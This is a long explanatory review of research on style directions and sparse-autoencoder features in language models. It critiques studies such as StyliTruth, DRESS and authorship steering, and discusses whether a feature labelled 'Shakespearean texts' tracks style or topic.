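That tendency is a reason to distrust a small cosine, because it applies to vectors that mean nothing. For two random vectors of d numbers, the cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about:

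√(2 / (πd))

The average absolute cosine between two random vectors is 0.07 for the 128 numbers of an attention head and 0.012 for the 4,096 numbers of an Alpaca-7B vector. A style direction and a topic direction in one head with a cosine of 0.05 would therefore be no closer to orthogonal than two random vectors. A topic direction that was mostly noise would give the same result. Real activations also vary much more along some directions than others, which makes chance cosines larger. A fairer baseline would use directions computed from shuffled labels.

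A style direction can have a small cosine with every topic direction and still be made up entirely of topic directions. For example, if a head has 128 topic directions, all at right angles to one another, and the style direction combines them equally, its cosine with each one is 1/√128, or about 0.09, which is close to chance. Pushing along that style direction would still shift every topic a little.

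DRESS also steers each head along 16 directions, which leaves fewer dimensions for encoding meaning separately from style. On average, a random direction in 128 dimensions has 16/128, or 12.5%, of its squared length in the space spanned by any 16 orthogonal directions. High dimension alone therefore doesn't keep content separate from those 16 directions. The directions that encode content would have to overlap with them systematically less than random directions do.

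Ma and colleagues plotted the answers from one attention head along its first two style directions, where Shakespearean and plain answers separated, and along the 17th and 18th, where they overlapped. They conclude that DRESS isolates style from meaning. But the method picked the first directions because the styles differ most along them, so the plot had to come out roughly this way. Plotting answers about different subjects along the same directions would be more informative. If those answers overlapped, the directions would carry little information about topic, though they could still carry other parts of meaning.

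Even if the directions for style and topic were at exact right angles within an attention head, that would guarantee little about the output. The small network in each layer is nonlinear, so a push along the style direction can change something other than style.

### Shakespearean style and the truth

Questions with known answers are a better test of whether the content stays the same. In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with the same Shakespearean pairs and asked it questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore style, judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was helpful.

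They suspected that style and truth share directions in some heads. For each head, they computed a style direction as usual and a truth direction by subtracting the average activation of false answers from that of true ones. In heads whose probes detected both style and truth well, the absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.64 standard deviations larger than in other heads (p = 0.01). In the other heads, it wasn't significantly larger than the absolute cosine between a style direction from one head and a truth direction from another.

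The comparison across heads is a good baseline for chance, because the fifth number in one head is unrelated to the fifth in another. For the same reason, it can't support Shen and colleagues' assumption that edits to different heads don't interfere. Each head's output passes through its own matrix before it joins the residual stream, so two edits that look unrelated inside their heads could point the same way in the stream.

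Their remedy starts from the style directions in a head, which form the columns of a matrix V. They remove from each truth difference t whatever lies along those directions:

t′ = t − V Vᵀ t

The method, called StyliTruth, then finds the main truth directions in what is left and pushes the model towards both style and truth as it writes. For example, if the style direction is (1, 0) and the truth direction is (0.6, 0.8), removing the style part of the truth direction leaves (0, 0.8), so a push towards truth no longer affects the style.

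This stops the truth push from affecting the style, but the style push is still (1, 0) and still changes the projection onto the original truth direction by 0.6. StyliTruth therefore compensates for any damage the style push does but does not prevent it.

| Method, Shakespearean style | Style | Meaning | True and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction in each selected head | 98.8% | 75.9% | 19.4% |
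| DRESS | 97.5% | 81.5% | 33.3% |
| StyliTruth | 97.5% | 84.0% | 38.9% |

Every truth score in this experiment is a multiple of 1/72, which suggests that the researchers used 72 questions. StyliTruth's lead over DRESS would then be only four answers. Its lead was larger on three smaller models, at 10 to 14 percentage points. But the comparison was unfair because StyliTruth's truth direction came from TruthfulQA's own answers, while DRESS used no information about truth.

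A fairer comparison keeps both pushes and leaves out only the step that separates them. Shen and colleagues report this comparison for the *Dream of the Red Chamber* style. Without that step, the share of true and helpful answers fell from 50.0% to 31.9%, which is decent evidence that the overlap between the two directions affects what Qwen writes.

It is harder to tell how much the Shakespearean style reduces truthfulness, because unsteered Qwen has no reported score on the English questions. On the Chinese questions, unsteered Qwen gave true and helpful answers 68% of the time, compared with 31% under DRESS. A similar fall in English seems likely.

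A fall like this may happen because steering garbles the text, rather than because style and truth are linked. The researchers' main example is the question of which birds can add up numbers as well as humans. Under DRESS, Qwen's answer began "N neth erst been documented", and they count the answer as untruthful. The opening looks like a mangled "never has it been documented", and the answer ends by saying that birds can't match the precision of man. It also claims that some birds learn arithmetic in academies, but its main point is correct.

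The direction might also make Qwen imitate someone from 1600, who would never have heard of computer viruses, so the model may invent an answer in character. One could test these explanations by steering with random vectors of the same length and by asking for Shakespearean English in an ordinary prompt, but Shen and colleagues report neither test. The cause would be disruption if the random vectors did as much harm as the Shakespearean direction, and the style itself if the prompt did.

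### Does the truth direction carry style?

The overlap could also arise because the truth direction contains style. Shen and colleagues state, without showing it, that the true and false answers in each pair share the same style, logic and length. True answers to TruthfulQA's questions often deny something or hedge, while false ones tend to state a myth flatly. A direction computed from such pairs could partly reflect a cautious, explanatory register.

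The steered answers fit this suspicion. With StyliTruth, Qwen wrote that "there is no evidence to suggest" that birds can add like humans, and that "it is important to note" that Nobel laureates come from many countries. Apart from the opening "Verily", this is the phrasing of a modern chatbot. Such phrases may well make answers safer without giving the model any better access to the truth. One StyliTruth answer repeats the popular myth that medieval scholars generally thought the Earth was flat.

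Another of their experiments, again in the Chinese style, supports the same conclusion. They steered Qwen towards the style, then had it rewrite its answer while they steered it towards truth. The share of true and helpful answers rose only from 33.1% to 34.7%, but the overall style score, which multiplies style, meaning and fluency, fell from 0.123 to 0.016. The truth direction may have pushed the text back towards plain language, or Qwen may have returned to its usual style once the style steering stopped. Pairs of true and false answers matched for hedging would help to decide between these explanations.

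The size of the subspaces adds to the doubt. Shen and colleagues argue that removing the style directions loses little information about truth, because these directions are few compared with the size of a head. But their best setting in the Chinese test used 64 style directions out of 128. By their formula, the loss would then be about half. The 64 truth directions would also fill the remaining space, so in the shared heads "truth" would include everything the method hadn't labelled as style. This choice affects the interpretation but not the results, since the scores were nearly as good with 16 directions.

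### Steering summaries by style and by topic

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 open models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used the simple formula, adding an average difference to the residual stream. They derived the readability direction from 100 pairs of summaries by Claude 3 Sonnet, each pair containing a simple and a sophisticated summary of the same invented article. They derived each topic direction by contrasting a description of that topic with descriptions of 49 others. Readability is close to register, so the study allows a rough comparison of style with topic under one method.

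Steering for either topic or readability hardly changed the scores for the other until strengths above about 2 ruined the text. We would expect this if the two directions were separate, but the article in the prompt already limits what a summary can be about, so the topic had little room to change. On Llama 3.2 1B, even steering for topic raised the average topic score only from 0.14 to 0.16 at a strength of 1, and to 0.25 at a strength of 2. The topic score also depends on typical topic words, so it wouldn't detect a false statement about the right subject.

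Their ratings of faithfulness are more useful. GPT-5 mini rated 250 summaries on scales from 0 to 1:

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the article |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

Braun and colleagues don't name the direction behind these figures, but the change in simplicity suggests that it was readability. At a strength of −1, the summaries became far more complex and lost only 0.04 in faithfulness. Style can therefore change a great deal with little loss of faithfulness, at least when the model has an article to work from. The Shakespearean answers may have drifted more partly because the model was answering from memory.

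Steering for sentiment introduced made-up facts more readily than steering for readability did. In one article, people criticised the airline Finnair after it wrongly claimed not to fly over Ukraine. When steered towards positive sentiment, Llama 3.2 1B wrote that people praised Finnair for reassuring its passengers. This supports Tikhonov and Yamshchikov's objection to treating sentiment as a style, since making that story positive requires changing what happened.

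Changing style can also alter a claim in less obvious ways. Another article reported a warning that the United States would cause a global economic disaster *unless* it raised its debt limit. With readability steering at strength −1 and a prompt asking for complex language, Llama 3.2 3B wrote that the country "is precipitating a global economic calamity". The output kept the topic but turned a conditional warning into a statement of fact. Because Braun and colleagues combined steering with a prompt, either could have caused the change.

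### Directions from prompts and from fine-tuning

Style directions can also come from system prompts instead of matched texts. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) gave chat models 10,000 instructions with and without a system prompt that described a style. They took the difference between the two sets of average activations at the last token before the reply, so the user's requests were the same in both averages. Their eight styles were happy, sad, concise, verbose, poetic, rap, Chinese and French. The last two are languages, and a sad answer may well differ from a happy one in content.

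They built the direction into the model's weights instead of adding it to the activations. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, and a direction r of length 1, they computed:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

This edit multiplies the component of the matrix's output along r by 1 + α. With the paper's usual α of 1.1 to 1.4, that component becomes 2.1 to 2.4 times as large. Ordinary steering adds the same vector regardless of what the model is doing, but this edit has no effect on a matrix whose output has no component along r.

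On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4 judged that 95% of the edited model's answers had the intended style, compared with 99% for a system prompt. The paper describes the edit as substantially better than system prompts on this measure, which contradicts its own figures. Average quality was 7.13 out of 10 for the edit, 7.62 for the prompt and 7.89 for the unedited model. The edited model lost 3.4 points on TruthfulQA but less than 1 point on each of six other tests of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed nearly the same pattern. The TruthfulQA loss is much smaller than the loss Shen and colleagues found for the *Dream of the Red Chamber* style, but it again suggests that changing style can make answers less truthful.

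The direction may well represent an instruction more than a style. At the last token before the reply, the model has been told to write poetry but hasn't written any yet. Part of the direction may represent only the presence of a system prompt, because the neutral condition had no prompt of similar length. A direction that represents the instruction "be poetic" could produce poems as reliably as one that represents poetic language. One could test which it is by running ordinary poems and prose through the model without instructions and checking whether the direction separates them.

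Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, argue that imperfectly matched pairs leave content in the style direction, a problem they call content pollution. To avoid this, they fine-tune a small add-on to the model on texts in one style, then subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same text. Using the same text for both models keeps the content identical.

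This removes differences between the texts used for the subtraction, but not differences in the fine-tuning data. The formal and informal texts used for fine-tuning don't have to be parallel. If the formal ones were mostly about law and the informal ones about football, fine-tuning could make the model favour legal content, and the result of the subtraction would include that preference.

The main test was conceptual complexity. Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards complex explanations gave an accuracy rating of 8.59 out of 10, while steering it towards simple ones gave 6.85. A plain average difference, also taken over all the tokens of the answer, gave 7.91 and 6.59. Accuracy was much lower for simple explanations with either method, so content pollution probably isn't the main cause. A simple explanation of a hard idea has to leave things out, some of which may be needed for accuracy. Complexity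 involves content as well as style, so this trade-off may not apply to Shakespearean English.

### Producing a style and recognising one

A model that can be steered to write in a style might still represent that style differently when it processes text. For example, Konen and colleagues trained vectors to reproduce exact lines. These vectors can make Alpaca produce Shakespeare's words, but they are not derived from how Alpaca processes his writing.

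A direction averaged from texts given to the model is better evidence because it reflects a real difference in how the model processes the two styles. Adding it is unlikely to produce the right style for unrelated reasons. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would help rule that out, but Konen, Ma and Shen and their colleagues report no such control for Shakespeare.

Even then, the direction might contribute little beyond the opening. It might only make "Verily" a likely first word, and the model may then keep up the style because it is continuing archaic English. A researcher could test this by steering only the first few words. If the rest of the answer were just as Shakespearean, the model would be continuing the style of its own earlier words, possibly using quite different directions. Erasing the added direction from the later tokens would then show whether the style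 still depended on it.

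## Is a style one direction, several directions or a set of separate features?

One direction can capture a narrow style such as formality fairly well. For an individual writer's style, combining several directions sometimes works better, but it isn't clear that the model represents the style as those separate parts. Researchers have also found separate features that seem to correspond to literary techniques, and one labeled "Shakespearean texts". Nobody appears to have tested whether that feature detects Shakespeare's style or Shakespeare as a subject.

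### One direction for each simple style

Researchers first looked for style directions in the vectors of single words. *Discovering Stylistic Variations in Distributional Vector Space Models via Lexical Paraphrases* (Niu and Carpuat, 2017) compared the vectors of words and phrases with roughly the same meaning, assuming that the differences between these vectors were mostly stylistic. The directions this comparison found helped predict how formal a word is.

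In *Representation Of Lexical Stylistic Features In Language Models' Embedding Space*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023) built one direction each for complexity, formality and figurativeness. Each direction was the average difference between the vectors in only seven pairs of examples. A pair for formality might be "purchase" and "buy". The method worked both in older word vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears, and in the text encoders BERT and RoBERTa, whose vectors depend on context. The older vectors did better on words and phrases, and the encoders did better on sentences. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their directions cover only word choice, not the overall style of a text.

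Shakespeare's style combines many features, including archaic words, inverted word order, verse and dense imagery. Subtracting the average activation for modern text from the average for Shakespearean text always gives a single direction, so finding one doesn't show that the style is a single feature. Suppose that archaic words add (1, 0) to an activation and inverted word order adds (0, 1). If every Shakespearean text has both features and modern texts have neither, the style direction is (1, 1). A sentence with archaic words in modern order and a sentence with modern words in archaic order then get the same score along it, about 0.71, so the score measures how Shakespearean a sentence is without distinguishing between the two features.

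### One direction for each part of a writer's style

In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) tried to find the parts of a style separately. They studied ordinary writers, mostly Reddit and Twitter users, and did their analysis on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They took a sample of a user's writing and had Llama rewrite it four times for each aspect of style, reversing that aspect and leaving the rest alone. A first-person passage would become third-person, for example. The direction for aspect d is:

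s_d = h(original) − average of h(rewrites that reverse d)

Here h is the average of the model's activations over all the tokens of a text. To check the rewrites, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate how much each one changed six aspects of style. The second column below gives the share of 200 rewrites in which the intended aspect changed most. The third concerns the geometry of the directions:

| Aspect | Intended aspect changed most | Share of the direction's length outside the shared component |
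|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.985 | 0.37 |
| Tone | 0.935 | 0.36 |
| Syntax | 0.870 | 0.55 |
| Perspective | 0.635 | 0.82 |
| Figurative language | 0.505 | 0.83 |
| Structure | 0.255 | 0.83 |

Llama could change vocabulary without changing much else, but it was poor at changing structure alone. By chance, the intended aspect would change the most about 17% of the time.

The directions for different aspects all had positive cosines with one another, averaged over 15 users. Tran and colleagues call the component these directions share an "authorship backbone". They removed it by subtracting the first principal component. The remaining parts, or residuals, averaged 63% of the original directions' length, and 60% of the pairs of residuals had negative cosines. The researchers conclude that a writer's style consists of a shared backbone plus separate parts that conflict with one another.

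Some shared component was inevitable, because every direction for a user starts from the same text and subtracts something Llama wrote. Anything that distinguishes the user's writing from Llama's will therefore appear in all of them. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the shared component may partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites, and suggest repeating the analysis with other models. Comparing the shared components of different users would also help. If these were nearly identical, they would mostly separate Reddit comments from Llama's prose rather than one author from another.

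The 63% figure makes the residuals sound larger than they are. The residual and the shared part are at right angles, so the squares of their lengths add up to the square of the whole direction's length. If the residual is 63% as long as the whole direction, the shared part is 78% as long. Some of the figures behind the average also can't be right. The paper gives standard deviations of 0.49 for perspective and 0.47 for structure. But a residual can't be longer than the whole direction, so every share must be between 0 and 1, and shares that average about 0.8 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.4.

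The negative cosines are weak evidence of conflict, because removing a shared component tends to create them. Suppose six directions share one component, and each also has a component of its own. The six individual components are equally long and at right angles to each other and to the shared one, so none of the directions conflict. Removing the first principal component subtracts the average of the six directions from each, which leaves every pair with a cosine of −0.2. In this example, all the pairs have negative cosines, compared with 60% in the study.

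Arithmetic alone wouldn't explain which pairs were negative. The residuals for perspective and structure pointed away from those for syntax and vocabulary. But perspective and structure are among the aspects that Llama was worst at isolating. Reversing the structure of a brief text also makes it longer, so part of the structure residual may reflect length.

### Do the separate parts carry style?

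Steering is a better test of whether the residuals matter. Tran and colleagues kept the shared direction u fixed and added the merged residuals r at various strengths:

v = u + λr

They used the encoder that Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen trained on Reddit conversations to score how similar the output was to the user's own writing. The score was 0.153 with the residuals reversed (λ = −1), 0.267 with no residuals, 0.339 at λ = 1 and 0.359 at λ = 1.5.

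The rise from 0.267 to 0.359 is hard to interpret, because adding residuals also makes the vector longer, and length strongly affects the score. With the shared direction alone, raising the overall strength from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the score from 0.088 to 0.267. The score also more than doubled between −1 and 1, which is a fairer comparison because those two vectors should be equally long. The residuals therefore seem to contain something that the encoder treats as the user's style.

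However, steering with only the residuals had little effect. It gave scores of −0.218 and −0.166, compared with −0.196 without steering. If the residuals were independent parts of a style, one would expect them to have some effect without the shared direction.

Combining aspects also helped little. The direction for figurative language scored 0.463 alone, while the best combination of four aspects scored 0.485 and a combination of all the aspects scored only 0.388. The method merges its directions into one vector for each layer before steering, so it still represents a user's style at each layer as a single direction. The experiment tests how best to estimate that direction. To show that a style has several independent parts, a researcher would have to change one part, such as sentence structure, while keeping the others the same.

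Tran and colleagues predicted that separating the aspects would help less with a simple style, and they report that a test on formality confirms this. Their figures support the prediction only when Llama made informal text formal. In that case, their method scored 0.568 on a rescaled version of the same measure, and a method that uses one contrast between styled and neutral text scored 0.563. When Llama made formal text informal, the scores were 0.772 and 0.457, a much larger gain than for Reddit users, where the scores were 0.676 and 0.552.

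Strong steering also destroyed the meaning. The similarity in meaning between the output and the source fell from 0.910 at a strength of 0.3 to 0.761 at 0.5 and 0.296 at 0.9, while the style score peaked at 0.5. In one example, the source is an argument that the footballer Wayne Rooney isn't for sale because his manager, Mourinho, still thinks he can play an important part at the club. The steered version ends "lol no u r soooo wrong lol" and never mentions Mourinho. A second authorship encoder gave its highest score at a strength of 0.9, where little meaning was left, so a high style score doesn't guarantee readable text.

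### Features that a network finds for itself

Tran and colleagues took their aspects of style from books on rhetoric and composition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns its own set of directions from a model's activations, without anyone telling it what to look for. It approximates each activation x as a sum:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, called an SAE feature, and b is a constant vector. The number fᵢ is how active the feature is on the current token. The SAE computes it with a set of weights wᵢ and an offset cᵢ:

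fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

A feature is therefore inactive unless wᵢ · x + cᵢ is above zero. Training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to describe each token with few features. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two common alternatives: keeping only the K most active features, or giving each feature its own threshold.

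In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and many others corresponded to people, places or abstract ideas. The SAEs' reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Whatever an SAE misses could include some of the style, so failing to find a feature for a style doesn't show that the model lacks one.

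An SAE may merge style and topic even when the model represents them separately. In the imaginary crossed collection, Shakespearean style added (2, 0) and love added (0, 3), so a Shakespearean love text sat at (2, 3). An SAE could describe this text with one feature for the style and another for love, at a penalty of 2 + 3 = 5. It could also use a single feature that points at (2, 3), at a penalty of √13, or about 3.6. If such texts are common, training may favour the single "Shakespearean love" feature. Keeping only the K most active features can also favour merging, because the merged feature takes up one of the K places instead of two.

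### A feature labelled "Shakespearean texts"

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, lists one labelled "Shakespearean texts" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The SAE has 131,072 features and reads the residual stream at layer 7, about a quarter of the way through the model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model wrote the label. The feature is active on 0.003% of tokens.

Labels like this usually come from the passages that activate a feature most, but this feature's page shows none, so readers can't check the label. The page does list the tokens that the feature's direction would promote most if it acted directly on the model's output. They include "SCI", ".setParameter" and "Robbie", none of which is Shakespearean. The label could still be right, because later layers can transform the direction before it affects the output, and the direct effects are tiny.

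Even an accurate label wouldn't show whether a feature represents style or topic. "Shakespearean texts" could mean texts that sound like Shakespeare, texts about him or passages from his plays. Templeton and colleagues require, for any proposed interpretation, that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that changing the feature has a matching effect on the model's behavior. Passages from *Hamlet* would satisfy the first requirement under all three readings.

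A small crossed design would help to tell them apart:

| | About software | About Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean diction | "Prithee tell me why the server hath crashed." | "Master Shakespeare hath writ a goodly play." |
| Modern prose | "Please tell me why the server has crashed." | "Mr Shakespeare has written a good play." |

A real test would need dozens of sentences in each group. The possible results would mean different things:

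| Sentences on which the feature is active | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both groups in Shakespearean diction | Style, or just archaic words |
| Both groups about Shakespeare | Topic |
| Only Shakespearean diction about Shakespeare | A combination of style and topic |
| All but modern prose about software | Either style or topic is enough |
| All four groups | Something more general than Shakespeare |
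| None | Actual passages from the plays, their layout, or a wrong label |

The third result would need checking, because the SAE's threshold could produce it. Suppose wᵢ · x + cᵢ is −3 when neither the style nor the topic is present, and Shakespearean diction and Shakespeare as a topic each add 2. Either one alone gives −1, so the feature is inactive, while both together give 1, so it is active. The feature would seem to require the combination, but recording the values before the threshold would reveal that style and topic contribute separately and equally.

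Even if the feature did track style, its label might be too specific. If it were just as active on the King James Bible, "archaic English" would be a more accurate label. Like the Shakespeare probe, it might also be detecting only archaic words. Neuronpedia reports no tests of this kind.

### Features for literary techniques

In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and Oliveira (2026) looked for features that correspond to writing techniques in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They began with "show, don't tell", the advice to convey an emotion through actions and sensory details instead of naming it. Each model wrote 60 scenes three times: freely, with instructions to avoid clichés, and with instructions to show rather than tell. In each model, the researchers picked the feature whose activity rose most from the free version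 to the "show, don't tell" version, then steered the model with it.

Gemma's steered account of a couple breaking up over dinner opens with "The clink of silverware against bone china" and conveys the scene mostly through sounds and objects. Llama's is less convincing because, although it includes streetlamps and a corner table, it also spells out the mood with "a melancholy veil" and hearts that weigh heavy. Presa and Oliveira rely on examples like these for this technique and don't report scores.

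Steering with the Llama feature also changed the model's answers about its inner experience, producing lines such as "my body is a story being read". The researchers describe the feature as having two roles. A simpler explanation is that it represents bodies and physical sensations, which would make it a feature for content that helps a writer show instead of tell. At higher strengths, steering turned the stories into academic prose, which neither explanation predicts.

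For each of two more techniques, they wrote 12 pairs of passages. Both passages in a pair had the same content, but only one used the technique. The first technique was defamiliarization, which means describing a familiar thing as if the narrator had never seen it. They found a Llama feature for defamiliarization that scored seven out of ten for specificity.

The second was free indirect discourse, in which a third-person narrator slips into a character's thoughts without saying so. "She thought that he was late again" might become "Late again. Of course he was." Presa and Oliveira found no clean feature for it, and the candidates they tried tended toward defamiliarization. They suggest that free indirect discourse depends on structure and on what a writer leaves out, such as "she thought", so a single feature may not be able to represent it.

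This would fit the idea that some styles are patterns across many features. But the failure could also come from the SAE or from using only 12 pairs of examples to search through 131,072 features. If every feature were equally likely to be more active on either passage in a pair, about 32 would, by chance, be more active on the passage with the technique in all 12 pairs. The real number is probably lower, because most features are inactive on most texts, but a researcher still has to steer with each candidate to see whether it has any effect.

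Their experiments on emotions show that a plausible label isn't enough to establish what a feature does. One Llama feature promoted words like "comedy" and "comedian", and a language model gave those words a perfect score for purity. But when Llama was steered with that feature, a panel of five models classified two of its three texts as embarrassed rather than amused. A feature that promoted vaguer words, such as "atmospheric" and "impact", produced awe every time. Steering with a randomly chosen feature made Llama incoherent, and the panel labelled six of the seven results "confusion". Without that control, the feature might have been catalogued as one for confusion.

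Individual neurons are even less selective. Of the 32,768 neurons that Enkhbayar examined in *Atomic Literary Styling*, 27,122 (83%) differed significantly in activity between Melville's prose and GPT-4's imitation, so such a difference does little to distinguish a neuron from the others. The strongest neurons were active on short words, clause boundaries and participial phrases, and Enkhbayar concludes that no single neuron represents literary style. This conclusion is plausible, but the paper supports it only weakly because its figures contradict one another.

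### Steering with many features at once

If a style is spread over many features, a researcher could steer with a set of them. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, using English translations of novels from seven languages, including *Pinocchio* and *Crime and Punishment*. Each novel had two professional translations, so the content was the same in both. Classifiers could tell the two human translations and a machine translation apart with an average accuracy of 86%.

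For each translator, the researchers gave the model 20 of that person's translated paragraphs and its own translations of the same paragraphs. They selected 40 SAE features whose activity best distinguished the two sets, then pushed those features towards their typical values for the translator while the model translated new paragraphs. The table shows the average probability that the classifier assigned to the intended translator:

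| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average difference in activations | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| SAE features | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Steering with features worked about as well as giving examples in the prompt, and it hardly changed the quality of the translations. It worked better than a single style direction on both Gemma models but worse on Llama. Llama had an SAE for only one layer, which may not have been the best layer for style, so this isn't a fair comparison.

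The features may also capture human translation in general more than they capture one translator's style. On Llama, the classifier gave the intended translator a probability of 0.31 and the other human translator 0.28. On the two Gemma models, the other translator got only 0.12 and 0.13, so the steering was more specific there. Some overlap between translators is to be expected, because the method picks features by comparing a human translator with a machine, not one human with another.

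At very high strengths, the classifiers labelled nearly all of the output as human in some languages, even though it was mostly nonsense. Scalena and colleagues showed that a set of 40 features can carry some of a translator's style. They didn't examine what the individual features represent, so their results don't show whether any one feature stands for a recognisable part of that style, such as a preference for long sentences.

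### Good labels for random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much more we can trust a feature's label if it predicts when the feature will be active. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE. Llama then used each label to judge whether the feature was active on marked words in a set of texts.

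For the largest model, the labels scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained original. The gap was wider for the smallest models. In another control, the researchers replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. As with probes on random networks, a consistent vector for each token seems to be enough for an SAE to find features that are easy to label.

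This doesn't undermine the steering results, which are about what a feature does and not how well its label fits. Nor does it mean that the features of trained and random models are alike. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on a given token. A feature active only on "thou" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on "thou", "thee", "hath" and "doth" has an entropy of 2 bits. In the random models, most features were active on only one or a few tokens in every layer, while in the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

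A feature for "thou" could therefore be accurately labeled "archaic pronouns" even in an untrained network. It would also look like a style feature in the two-by-two test if all the Shakespearean sentences contained "thou", whether they were about servers or plays. The Llama feature would be evidence of something more abstract only if it were active on Shakespearean sentences that contain none of the usual archaic words, and if a similar SAE trained on a copy of Llama with random weights had no feature that did the same.
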